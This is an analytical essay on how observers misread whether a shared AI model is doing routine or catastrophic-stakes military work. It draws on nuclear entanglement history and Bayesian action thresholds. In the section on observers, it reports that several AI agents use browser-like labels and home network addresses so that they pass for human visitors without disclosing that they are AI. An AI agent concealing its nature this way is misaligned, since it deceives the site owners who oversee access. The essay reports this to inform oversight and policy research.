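# When one AI system does both routine and catastrophic-stakes work: how observers misread its role, and how the roles could be told apart

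## What it means for one AI system to hold two roles

People can use a general-purpose AI model for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each one. The same model can draft a travel claim, write code, summarise a scientific paper or compare battlefield reports. Governments and armed forces now use such models for office work, and have begun to use them where a mistake could kill a great many people. Someone watching from outside these organisations, or sometimes from inside, may be unable to tell which kind of work a model is doing.

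A defence ministry might use the same AI model for two jobs. A clerk gives it a long budget to summarise. An intelligence officer gives it a stack of reports on a neighbour's troop movements to summarise, and a commander will read that summary before deciding whether to put forces on alert. In both cases the model turns documents into a page of prose, and the chips do the same kind of arithmetic. Either way, a satellite would show a data centre drawing power, and a tap on the line would most likely pick up encrypted traffic of about the same size.

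The pair is invented but close to real deployments. In August 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its uses include filling out travel forms. Three months earlier, the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* had announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, would deploy their AI on classified networks, in part to "augment warfighter decision-making". The announcement names the companies but not the models, so a reader of both releases cannot tell whether OpenAI's product on the classified networks runs on the same model as ChatGPT Mil.

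### Models, agents and roles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Two systems with different names and owners can therefore use the same model.

An agent is a model with tools and permission to take a series of actions toward a goal. Definitions vary a good deal, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose not to adopt one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used working criteria to select its 30 products. Each product had to do most of a task without step-by-step direction, make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle incomplete instructions.

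A role is the job a system is doing at a given moment. The system's instructions, tools, permissions and users determine its role, so one system can change roles from one request to the next. A catastrophic-stakes role is one in which an error or misunderstanding could contribute to mass death, war or the loss of vital systems.

"Contribute to" makes that definition broad, and there is a case for the breadth. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats non-nuclear military uses of AI as relevant to the risk of nuclear escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, goes further and argues that chatbots used well outside the nuclear command system could still influence assessments that shape nuclear decisions, sometimes without any record of the chatbot's involvement. But a definition this wide could also cover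 much of an army's routine paperwork. A workable limit is to require an identifiable path from the system's output to a decision or a machine of that kind. The officer's summary meets this requirement because a commander will act on it, but the clerk's budget summary does not unless someone uses it in a mobilisation plan.

Role ambiguity occurs when an observer cannot tell from the available signs which role a system is in. It depends on the observer as much as on the system, so the role is not ambiguous to the intelligence officer, who knows what the summary is for.

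### Where two uses can be shared and where they can separate

Two uses of AI most often have a model's weights in common, the numbers that are set in training and largely determine the model's output for a given input. The reason is cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, Bengio and colleagues estimate, while copying one costs almost nothing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of running copies. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so an observer who knows which model is running learns very little about the job it is doing.

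Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), the closest earlier treatment of the whole problem, stresses that fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, so converting a civilian model to military use could be cheap. An inspector would learn more about the user's purpose from the fine-tuning data than from the original training data. But the inspector would have to obtain it first, and the finished weights sit in files small enough to move without easy detection.

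Instructions are even easier to change. An operator can put a page of text ahead of every request ("you assist the finance office") and replace it in seconds, with no physical trace. Changing tools and permissions takes somewhat more work, because engineers have to connect the model to a folder, a browser, a sensor feed or a channel that carries orders. Even so, the change can happen within one conversation. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-using agent, both answers questions and acts on websites through a single interface, and that users may not anticipate which request will set off real actions.

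Organisations usually separate an AI system's roles officially by data and network. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the military version is a custom product in government cloud infrastructure, and its data stays in the government environment and does not train the company's public models. The Pentagon grades its cloud environments by "Impact Level". Vincent explains that Level 5, which ChatGPT Mil has cleared, is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official label. These separations may be real, but the only evidence a foreign government has of them is the announcement.

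The chips that run a model reveal much less about its use than the equipment it is connected to. Hickey rates how well an observer could tell civilian from military use as low to medium for computing power and high for military hardware. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is sensible. The Aegis missile defence system can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is poor at most other things, so a state that deploys it reveals something about which threat it has in mind. A general model that predicts the path of a medium-range missile may also predict the path of a long-range one, which makes the deployment less informative. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

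That leaves the people. Whether a system is civilian or military, in Hickey's words, "depends on who the user is". The users come closest to settling the question of role, and they are also the hardest thing to observe from a distance. For the clerk and the officer, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Budget summary | Intelligence summary | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
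| Weights | Model A | Model A | At most, the name of the model |
| Fine-tuning | Office documents | Past intelligence reports | Nothing |
| Instructions | Be brief, flag overspending | Flag signs of attack | Nothing |
| Tools and permissions | Read one folder | Read sensor feeds, send to a command post | Only actions that reach outside systems |
| Data | Accounts | Classified reports | Nothing |
| Network | Unclassified | Classified | An announced security level |
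| Hardware | Government cloud | Secure site, or a shared one | Buildings, power lines, cooling |
| Human users | A clerk | An officer and a commander | Little, short of espionage |

Only the weights are the same, and an outsider can inspect almost none of the rest.

### Four observers

A rival state has the broadest view of any observer, but the least detailed. It can read public statements and photograph data centres. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a June commentary from Fudan University, described the American classified-network agreements using a public statement from the Department of War. Daley says analysts could also infer a laboratory's development schedule by combining power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and the movement of supplies. Most of this work concerns training, which is a large industrial event. Roles appear later, when the finished model is in use, and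 neither Daley nor Hickey offers a way to tell one summary from another by watching the data centre. More access would help, but states have good reason to refuse it. Logs detailed enough to show what a cluster is doing would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and which sites do secret work. Spies and intercepted messages can fill some of the gap, but unevenly.

By contrast, the owner of a system that an agent uses, such as a website or a company database, sees a few requests in detail but not the wider task behind them. The requests arrive with a network address and a line of text naming the software that sent them. Of the 30 agents in the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that an owner could check. Six use labels resembling those of the ordinary Chrome browser, with home or local network addresses, so that they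 pass for human visitors. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. These counts rest on public documents up to the end of 2025, and the team ran no tests of its own, so some agents may be more open about what they are than their documents suggest. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Even a valid signature identifies only the product, not the task it is carrying out.

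The operator, the organisation that deploys the model, writes its instructions, grants its permissions and can keep logs, so it should know which role the model is in. In practice this knowledge is often divided among several parties. When a business builds an agent on a vendor's platform, as Staufer and colleagues describe with the software firm HubSpot, the vendor cannot foresee every setting in which the agent will run, and the business cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. Twelve of the 30 products they reviewed either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Shanahan worries that nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI has shaped their picture of events, and wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. However, a drafter lower in the chain who thought the job was routine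 would have no reason to mention using AI.

The model is an observer only in the sense that it receives information, which doesn't imply that it is aware. Its input may include its instructions, a list of tools, some documents and the user's request, which can be more than any outsider sees. But the model generally can't check any of this independently. It can't confirm, for example, that a user described as a finance clerk is one, and a well-written exercise can contain the same words as a real emergency. The input also doesn't normally show where the output will go next or what other copies of the model are doing.

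### Two ways to misread a role

A false alarm occurs when an observer mistakes a routine activity for a catastrophic-stakes one. For example, a rival might notice heavy computing at a defence ministry in the last week of the financial year and take budget work for war planning. False reassurance is mistaking a catastrophic-stakes activity for a routine one, as when the rival attributes the same load to budget work and misses preparations for an attack.

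The volume of routine work makes observers more likely to make the second mistake. In September, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure for the Pentagon portal that hosts ChatGPT Mil. With so much routine use, an observer who always guessed "routine" would nearly always be right but would miss every case of catastrophic-stakes work. A more suspicious observer would miss fewer of those cases but raise more false alarms. To reduce both errors at once, observers need signs that are much more likely in one role than in the other.

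### Error, misuse and dual use

Role ambiguity can do harm even when the model works correctly and everyone involved obeys the law. This distinguishes it from ordinary error, or malfunction, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. If the officer's summary has the wrong number of tanks, that is an error even if everyone understands what the summary is for. Role ambiguity also differs from misuse, which requires someone who intends harm. The three can occur together. An attacker may disguise an intrusion as a routine task, and an operator who mistakes the role may skip checks that would have caught an error.

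The concept closest to role ambiguity is "dual-use", which describes technologies with both civilian and military applications. Export officials apply the label before goods ship, based on what a buyer could do with them. Hickey gives the example of US controls on selling advanced chips to China, which coarsely restrict civilian and military capacity alike. Role ambiguity concerns what a system is doing now, after the sale. It also involves separating routine from catastrophic-stakes work, rather than civilian from military. Filling in a travel form on a Pentagon network is military and routine, while a civilian agent with control of a power grid would hold a catastrophic-stakes role. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to reach energy management and other critical infrastructure in the near future. Hickey's framework, built to tell civilian from military, would misclassify both cases for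 this purpose, though much of its reasoning about what observers can see still applies.

The word "entanglement" comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share missiles, bases or command networks, or that threaten one another's. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces it to the political scientist John Steinbruner in 2000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, already applies it to AI, but only to AI-enabled conventional weapons that become linked to nuclear risks. Extending it to any AI system that shares layers between routine and catastrophic-stakes roles is an analogy that needs testing. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* argues that the historical record does not support even the original theory. AI models also differ from missiles, which have a location and a range that an observer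 can hope to learn. A model can change roles with a new page of instructions, and a thousand copies of it can hold different roles at once.

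## How nuclear and conventional forces became hard to tell apart

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described the danger of entangled forces nearly two decades before Steinbruner gave it that name. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) argued that a major conventional war would push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. He expanded this argument into a book about the military competition in Europe during the 1980s, *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992). In his account, ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air can lead to nuclear escalation without an accident or a leader who prefers it, because the fighting damages things that nuclear forces depend on.

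A navy may hunt an enemy's attack submarines only to protect its own ships. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that the enemy may have no way of knowing whether its nuclear missile submarines are also being hunted. This may lead to what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side reads the other's deliberate act as a graver threat than was intended.

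### How the forces became mixed

For much of the Cold War, observers could infer a ballistic missile's warhead from its range. Early missiles were so inaccurate that a conventional warhead was hardly worth firing. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) cites a 1961 US estimate that the Soviet SS-1B had an accuracy of 900 metres, meaning that about half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. One such missile had roughly a 5 per cent chance of a direct hit on a building the size of the Pentagon. Accuracy gets worse with distance, so missiles with ranges beyond a few hundred kilometres carried only nuclear warheads. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever the warhead. Since then guidance has improved and the treaty has collapsed, so observers can no longer infer the warhead from the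 range.

China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its DF-21 has nuclear and conventional variants that look much alike. Aircraft have had both roles from the start. The B-29 that bombed Hiroshima was designed for conventional bombs, and every US aircraft now qualified to deliver nuclear weapons also has a conventional role. Acton could find only one American nuclear aircraft in the whole nuclear age that had no conventional role, the B-58, which the air force retired in 1970.

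Nuclear and conventional forces also share bases. Some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, Russia keeps strategic bombers at the same airfields as other aircraft, and some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades. An attack on the conventional forces at such a base can destroy some of the nuclear forces by mistake.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which warn of attack and carry nuclear orders, are a less obvious case. Many of them now serve conventional war too. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but also spot conventional missiles in a regional war and alert the defences that shoot them down. NSI's *Outer Space Earthly Escalation* likewise describes crucial conventional and nuclear space missions as deeply entangled. Money is a large part of the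 reason. Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces would mean buying more of them, as Acton notes, and cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer spares.

A satellite can acquire a second role without its owner changing anything. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders, which ballistic-missile radars would mostly fail to detect. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, early-warning satellites will become Russia's best means of detecting their launch. Those satellites, which may have had no role in conventional war before, would then have one, and US commanders would have a new reason to attack them.

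### Guessing the warhead

Acton divides errors about warheads into false positives, where an observer mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and false negatives, where the observer makes the reverse error. These correspond closely to false alarm and false reassurance.

Both occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, so the military badly underestimated Cuba's defences when it planned an invasion. American leaders also assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba had nuclear weapons. Acton thinks such assumptions are common, because leaders tend to assume the worst when analysts can't determine whether a weapon is nuclear.

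Some ambiguity is deliberate. In July 1948, three weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the US government announced that it was sending "atomic-capable" B-29s to Europe. Some B-29s could carry atomic bombs, but the ones it sent had not been modified to do so. In 2017, by contrast, the US air force flew B-1B bombers near Korea as a conventional show of resolve. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and engineers had since altered it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea nevertheless called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". Acton allows that this may have been propaganda, but if it was sincere, even a physical modification had not convinced North Korea, the observer for whom it mattered most, that the bombers were conventional.

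Most of the debate has concerned weapons already in flight. Acton argues that the time before launch is probably more dangerous. Once a missile is in the air, leaders have minutes to make an almost binary choice between waiting and firing. A mobile missile or a bomber can sit in view for days. In that time a worried government has many options short of nuclear war, so it is more likely to act. In the 1973 Yom Kippur War, US officials wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This belief helped cause a US nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to start its own.

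### Three routes from a damaged satellite to a nuclear crisis

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) shifted the argument from weapons to the satellites, radars and transmitters that support them, many of which are in orbit or far from any likely battlefield. The danger begins with what Acton calls an incidental attack. To gain an advantage in a conventional war, one side strikes a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which also weakens the other side's control of its nuclear forces. Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to escalation.

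**Crisis instability** is the oldest of them, and it starts from a state's fear that an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces before it can use them. Suppose US forces destroy Russian early-warning satellites because the satellites are helping Russia defend against conventional strikes. Russian commanders, now less able to detect a nuclear attack, infer that the United States may be about to strike their nuclear forces. They begin the launch sequence for intercontinental missiles so that they can fire at very short notice if their ground radars detect an attack or go silent. They might also disperse mobile missiles and put bombers on alert, purely to protect them. American officers see these preparations and may infer that Russia plans to strike first.

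This example depends on the attack being against Russian satellites. An attack on American satellites would work differently, because US leaders currently have little fear of losing their whole nuclear force. Acton's two newer routes show how a state that feels fairly secure could still escalate.

In the **misinterpreted warning** scenario, Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences are shooting them down with the help of early-warning satellites. Russia attacks the satellites to get its missiles through. Because the satellites also help defend the American homeland against a small nuclear strike, US officers infer that Russia is preparing the way for one. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, considers it possible that the United States would then use nuclear weapons, most likely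 a few of them to frighten Russia into backing down. A nuclear threat would be more likely, as would conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia. Such strikes would widen the war if the United States had avoided them until then. A nuclear threat would also be dangerous, because a government whose threat fails may feel bound to carry it out. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 had already threatened to consider nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

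The **damage-limitation window** can arise even if no one believes a nuclear attack is coming. US strategy for nuclear war includes trying to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before they land, which means finding mobile missiles and guiding interceptors. Both tasks depend heavily on satellites. Suppose that China begins to attack those satellites in a conventional war, or looks ready to. American leaders see that they are losing the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and conclude that they must act now because it will be too late once the war turns nuclear. Their likely actions are much the same as before: threats, and strikes to protect the remaining satellites.

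The United States couldn't disarm Russia or China, and Acton added a preface to the article to say so. A reader might therefore object that no such window exists, but the route depends only on American leaders being reluctant to give up an option in their war plans, perhaps without understanding how badly it would work.

None of these routes has ever been followed to the end. The evidence for them concerns plans and beliefs, and some of the best of it comes from outside the United States.

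### Russian and Chinese views

*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) includes a Russian chapter by Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov and a Chinese one by Tong Zhao and Li Bin. Both perspectives matter because escalation depends on what the other side believes, and until then the debate had been almost entirely American.

Arbatov's team confirm an important step in the first route. The loss of early-warning satellites could lead Russia to start its launch sequence, though under standard procedures the launch would probably wait until ground radars confirmed an attack or stopped working. They doubt that the United States could disarm Russia with conventional weapons, but Russian leaders worry about it and might respond with a limited nuclear strike or even strike first. They also report that Russian strategists largely dismiss inadvertent escalation, because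 the strategists assume that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational and deliberate. Arbatov's team attribute the shared bases to economy and administrative convenience.

Zhao and Li say the risks are real and growing, but that Chinese policy choices make them somewhat less serious than many foreigners think. Most Chinese experts completely trust their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American talk of escalation is meant to obstruct China's military modernisation. Yet some of these experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider destroying US early-warning satellites so that its regional missiles get through. This is almost exactly Acton's second route, but these experts present it as a sensible tactic for the attacker.

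According to Zhao and Li, China has become less willing to separate its nuclear and conventional forces because it has found that mixing them may deter attacks on the conventional ones, though it did not mix them for that reason. Acton concludes from both chapters that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely have little reason to prevent it in peacetime, and are more likely in wartime to read an ambiguous act as part of a hostile plan.

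### A research rocket and a missile that Congress refused

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and distance closely matched those of the Trident II, the nuclear missile carried by US submarines. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase". The rocket flew away from Russia, and the alert ended without a Russian launch.

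Norway's foreign ministry had announced the experiment a month earlier, and the announcement would have prevented the false alarm if it had reached the radar crews. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error probably kept the message from reaching Russian officials, and nobody told the crews.

How close the incident came to war is open to dispute. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but questions that claim. One rocket, in a year without a serious crisis between Russia and the United States, was a weak reason to expect a nuclear attack. The episode is good evidence that a harmless launch can set off a warning that reaches a head of state, but much weaker evidence of what a Russian president would have done with the same warning during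 a war.

Eleven years later, the Pentagon proposed putting conventional warheads on two of the Trident II missiles on each of twelve submarines, so that a president could hit a distant target, such as a terrorist meeting, within about an hour. The other missiles on those submarines would stay nuclear. Congress declined to fund the plan for 2007 and again for 2008, largely because a Russian radar crew could not have told a conventional Trident from a nuclear one.

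Analysts still disagree about whether such fears are justified. In Acton's account, optimists argue that a handful of incoming missiles could not threaten Russia's nuclear force, so Russia would have no rational reason to fire back before they landed. Pessimists answer that Russia might mistake a small strike for the start of a large one, and that even a slight chance of that mistake is too great a risk. Congress in effect sided with the pessimists, so nobody has learned how Russia would have reacted.

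### The case against entanglement theory

In their 2021 Atlantic Council brief, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa argue that the danger is overstated. They mainly dispute the "use it or lose it" idea that a state about to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma, because a frightened government can also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Launching a nuclear attack on a country that can certainly retaliate is almost always worse than any of these, because it invites the strike the government fears. Nearly all deterrence theory assumes that leaders understand this. Kroenig and Massa see no reason why a secure ability to retaliate, if it deters nuclear attack, should stop doing so when the potential attacker feels vulnerable.

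Talmadge, writing about a war between the United States and China, argued that Chinese leaders might see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad" response to a threat to their deterrent. Kroenig and Massa reply that one or two nuclear explosions frighten an enemy mainly because more may follow. A state whose remaining weapons are vulnerable can't make that threat convincingly, and a limited strike gives the United States a reason to destroy those weapons.

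Short warning times make a quick nuclear response even harder. Stealthy aircraft may give no warning, and a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify it, reach the national leader, get a decision, send the order and launch.

Weapons that could have carried nuclear or chemical warheads have been used in several conflicts without leading to nuclear use. American B-29s dropped conventional bombs in the Korean War while US leaders were making nuclear threats and Soviet pilots were secretly fighting the bombers. During the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used dual-capable B-52s and Tomahawk missiles and wrecked Iraq's command system early on, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. Iraq also fired Scud missiles at Israel. The missiles could have carried chemical warheads, but Israel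 did not respond with nuclear weapons. India has bombed Pakistani forces or territory with nuclear-capable Mirage jets in several crises since 1999.

Kroenig and Massa go further and suggest that dual use may help to keep the peace. An enemy planning a disarming strike has to target every missile that might be nuclear, so each additional one makes success less certain. A state whose forces are collapsing may seek peace sooner. Commanders may also avoid attacking shared systems if they believe an attack could bring a nuclear response.

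This last benefit depends on commanders believing the danger is real, so the more persuasive Kroenig and Massa's case is, the less entanglement will deter them. Kroenig and Massa partly accept this, since they advise the United States not to rely on nuclear threats to protect its satellites.

### How much the historical record can settle

Acton had published most of an answer to the brief before it appeared. The six-minute calculation applies to a bomber on its way to a target, not to a mobile missile that analysts watch for a week before any launch. Acton also thought that threats, dispersals and wider conventional strikes were more likely responses than direct nuclear use, and each of these can mislead the other side in turn.

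The two positions are closer than they look, because several of the safer choices Kroenig and Massa suggest for a frightened government, such as putting nuclear bombers on alert or moving mobile missiles, are steps that Acton expects an enemy to misread. Kroenig and Massa argue persuasively that a single misreading would seldom make a nuclear launch attractive, but they say less about a chain of misreadings, where each government chooses the cautious option and the other sees it as a threat. They concede that higher alert levels might raise the risk of a nuclear accident, and that this may deserve further study.

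The historical record is too short to show which of them is right. Suppose that nuclear states have used dual-capable weapons in thirty crises (an invented number) and that none led to nuclear use. If the risk had been one in twenty each time, the chance of getting through all thirty safely would still have been 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. That record would be strong evidence against a risk of one in five, which would leave only about a one in eight hundred chance of getting through all thirty, but it would not rule out a risk of one in twenty, which most people would still find intolerable.

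There are no relevant cases for Acton's routes. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other, and that no one has blinded the command system of a nuclear-armed state. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Indian and Pakistani air strikes were limited, which may be why they stayed conventional. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional force can coerce a nuclear opponent only when the attacker respects certain thresholds and has strong nuclear forces of its own.

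There is more historical evidence about the earlier steps. Governments have misjudged which weapons were nuclear, as in Cuba, and in 1973 a mistaken belief about warheads contributed to a nuclear alert. So it is reasonable to treat misreading as common, escalation to an alert as possible, and the risk of further escalation to nuclear war as impossible to measure.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

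Posen, Acton and their critics wrote about weapons, satellites and malware, and some of their arguments apply better than others to AI models.

Malware is the closest parallel to an AI agent. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explains that a state that finds foreign code in its nuclear command network may not be able to work out what the code does before its leaders have to respond. Code that only spies can look like code that sabotages. Even if analysts establish that it can only spy, whoever planted it could use the same security hole for an attack. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials discovered a break-in to military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. An observer trying to infer an AI agent's purpose from its actions has a similar problem and may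 have just as little time.

Organisations share models to save money, as they do satellites. A model can also gain a new role because of what others do, much as Russia's satellites would gain one if gliders were deployed. If a warning centre starts to rely on summaries that a logistics office's model has produced for years, that model now has a catastrophic-stakes role, and its operator may not know. A rival that disrupts the service to slow down supplies would then also interfere with warning of attack, which is Acton's second route with a model in place of the satellite.

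Unlike a missile, a model's weights can be stored in many places at once, so destroying one data centre leaves every other copy intact. The fear of permanently losing a capability, which drives crisis instability, should therefore be weaker for AI, although chips and communication lines remain vulnerable.

Changing a weapon's role takes work that an observer can sometimes see, such as modifying a bomber or bringing warheads out of storage. A model's role can change in seconds, so a correct judgement of it may be out of date before it reaches anyone who needs it. A model also has no outward shape. Arms-control treaties have been able to require visible differences between aircraft because aircraft have bomb bays and wings to inspect.

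The analogy is also less alarming because states have built radars, procedures and forces to deal with a sudden missile attack, while no comparable system is known to exist for responding to suspicious activity by an AI model. Kroenig and Massa's doubts about hasty nuclear responses therefore apply even more strongly to AI. A misread model is more likely to add to suspicion in an existing crisis than to start a war by itself.

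That suspicion could be hard to dispel. The Russian officers of 1995 could track the rocket until it was plainly no threat, and a state learns that a missile warning was false when nothing lands. Acton observes that no comparable event disproves a suspected cyberattack, because a state that doubts its ability to detect one can believe it is under attack without any sign. The same would be true of a government that suspects a rival's AI of planning a war while also doing routine work such as accounting.

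## How an observer guesses which role is active

A government that suspects a rival's AI of planning a war has some idea of how likely that is before it sees any particular sign. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a sign should change that belief. Let K stand for the catastrophic-stakes role, R for the routine role and s for the sign, such as a surge of computing at a defence ministry. The odds of K after seeing the sign equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more often the sign appears in K than in R:

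P(K | s) / P(R | s) = [P(s | K) / P(s | R)] × [P(K) / P(R)]

The first term on the right is the likelihood ratio. For illustration, suppose a ministry planning a war shows a surge in 90 per cent of weeks, and a ministry doing its accounts shows a surge in 30 per cent. The ratio is 3. If an observer initially puts the chance of war planning at 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99. A surge raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of just under 3 per cent. If surges were equally common in both roles, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1 per cent, so any alarm would come entirely from what the observer already believed.

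Many military signs are nearly this uninformative. During the border clashes between the Soviet Union and China in March 1969, Soviet leaders raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days. Perkovich (2026) writes that a government might do this to prepare a launch, to show an enemy how serious matters are, or to protect the missiles from attack. A bad instrument also moves the ratio towards 1. In 1973, the United States believed that Soviet warheads were on their way to Egypt because a detector registered radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter. According to Acton, tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation that was not there.

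### How much suspicion justifies a response

Doctors face a similar choice when they can't be sure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. The probability that justifies acting depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

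Let p be the observer's probability that the role is catastrophic. Responding to a routine activity costs C, the price of a false alarm. Failing to respond to a catastrophic one costs H, the harm that timely action would have avoided. On average, then, responding costs (1 − p)C and doing nothing costs pH. The two are equal when pH = (1 − p)C, which gives the threshold:

p* = C / (C + H)

Above p*, the observer does better to respond. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) credit this threshold to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The two published it almost fifty years earlier in the equivalent form 1/(r + 1), where r is H/C.

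For example, if C is 5 and H is 100, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 5/105, or about 0.048. Suppose the observer sees a surge of computing that is equally likely in either role. In calm times its prior, meaning its belief before the surge, is 0.01. The expected loss is 4.95 from responding and 1 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. In a crisis its prior is 0.2. The same surge now leaves an expected loss of 4 from responding and 20 from doing nothing, so it responds. The ministry that owns the system knows that nothing has changed on its side, and may see the response as unprovoked.

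The threshold also depends on the response the observer is considering. A question over a hotline risks almost nothing, so a slight suspicion justifies it. A nuclear launch against a country that can retaliate risks so much that p* is close to 1, which is roughly what Kroenig and Massa argued for the Atlantic Council. Alerts and cyberattacks fall in between. If C were 50 instead of 5, the threshold would be one third, and the crisis prior of 0.2 would no longer justify responding.

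Raising H has the opposite effect. If H is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.005, and the observer should respond even in calm times. An observer that can imagine a large enough disaster will therefore always find a reason to act, unless it also counts the rival's reaction to a false alarm as part of C. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. Without answers, an operator can't estimate its rival's C and H, or how close its own routine work comes to provoking a response.

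A state can reduce H by making itself harder to hurt. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long.

### Marks, fakes and signals

Suppose that routine systems carry a mark that outsiders can check. Systems in routine use carry it 95 per cent of the time, and systems in disguised catastrophic use carry a faked one at a rate f. Seeing the mark multiplies the odds of a catastrophic role by f/0.95. In the crisis example those odds begin at 1 to 4, and the observer stops responding only when they fall below 1 to 20, so f must be below 0.19 for the mark to prevent a response. If a disguised operator can fake the mark a quarter of the time, seeing it lowers the observer's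 belief in a catastrophic role from 0.2 to about 0.06, which is still high enough for the observer to respond.

| Belief before seeing the mark | Response without a mark system? | The mark prevents a response if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No | Any value |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.05 |

So the mark has to be hardest to fake when suspicion is highest. The mark also creates a new problem, because one routine use in twenty lacks it. In calm times, with f at 0.19, a missing mark raises the observer's belief from 0.01 to about 0.14, well above the threshold. An honest office whose mark fails would then draw a response that nobody would have considered before the marks existed.

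The rate f also depends on whether faking is worth the trouble. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, covers cases like this, in which a sender knows something about itself and a receiver sees only what the sender chooses to show. In a pooling outcome, every type of sender gives the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing and keeps its prior. In a separating outcome, different types give different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. If f were 0.95, the two roles would pool completely. If f were zero, seeing the mark would prove that the role was routine.

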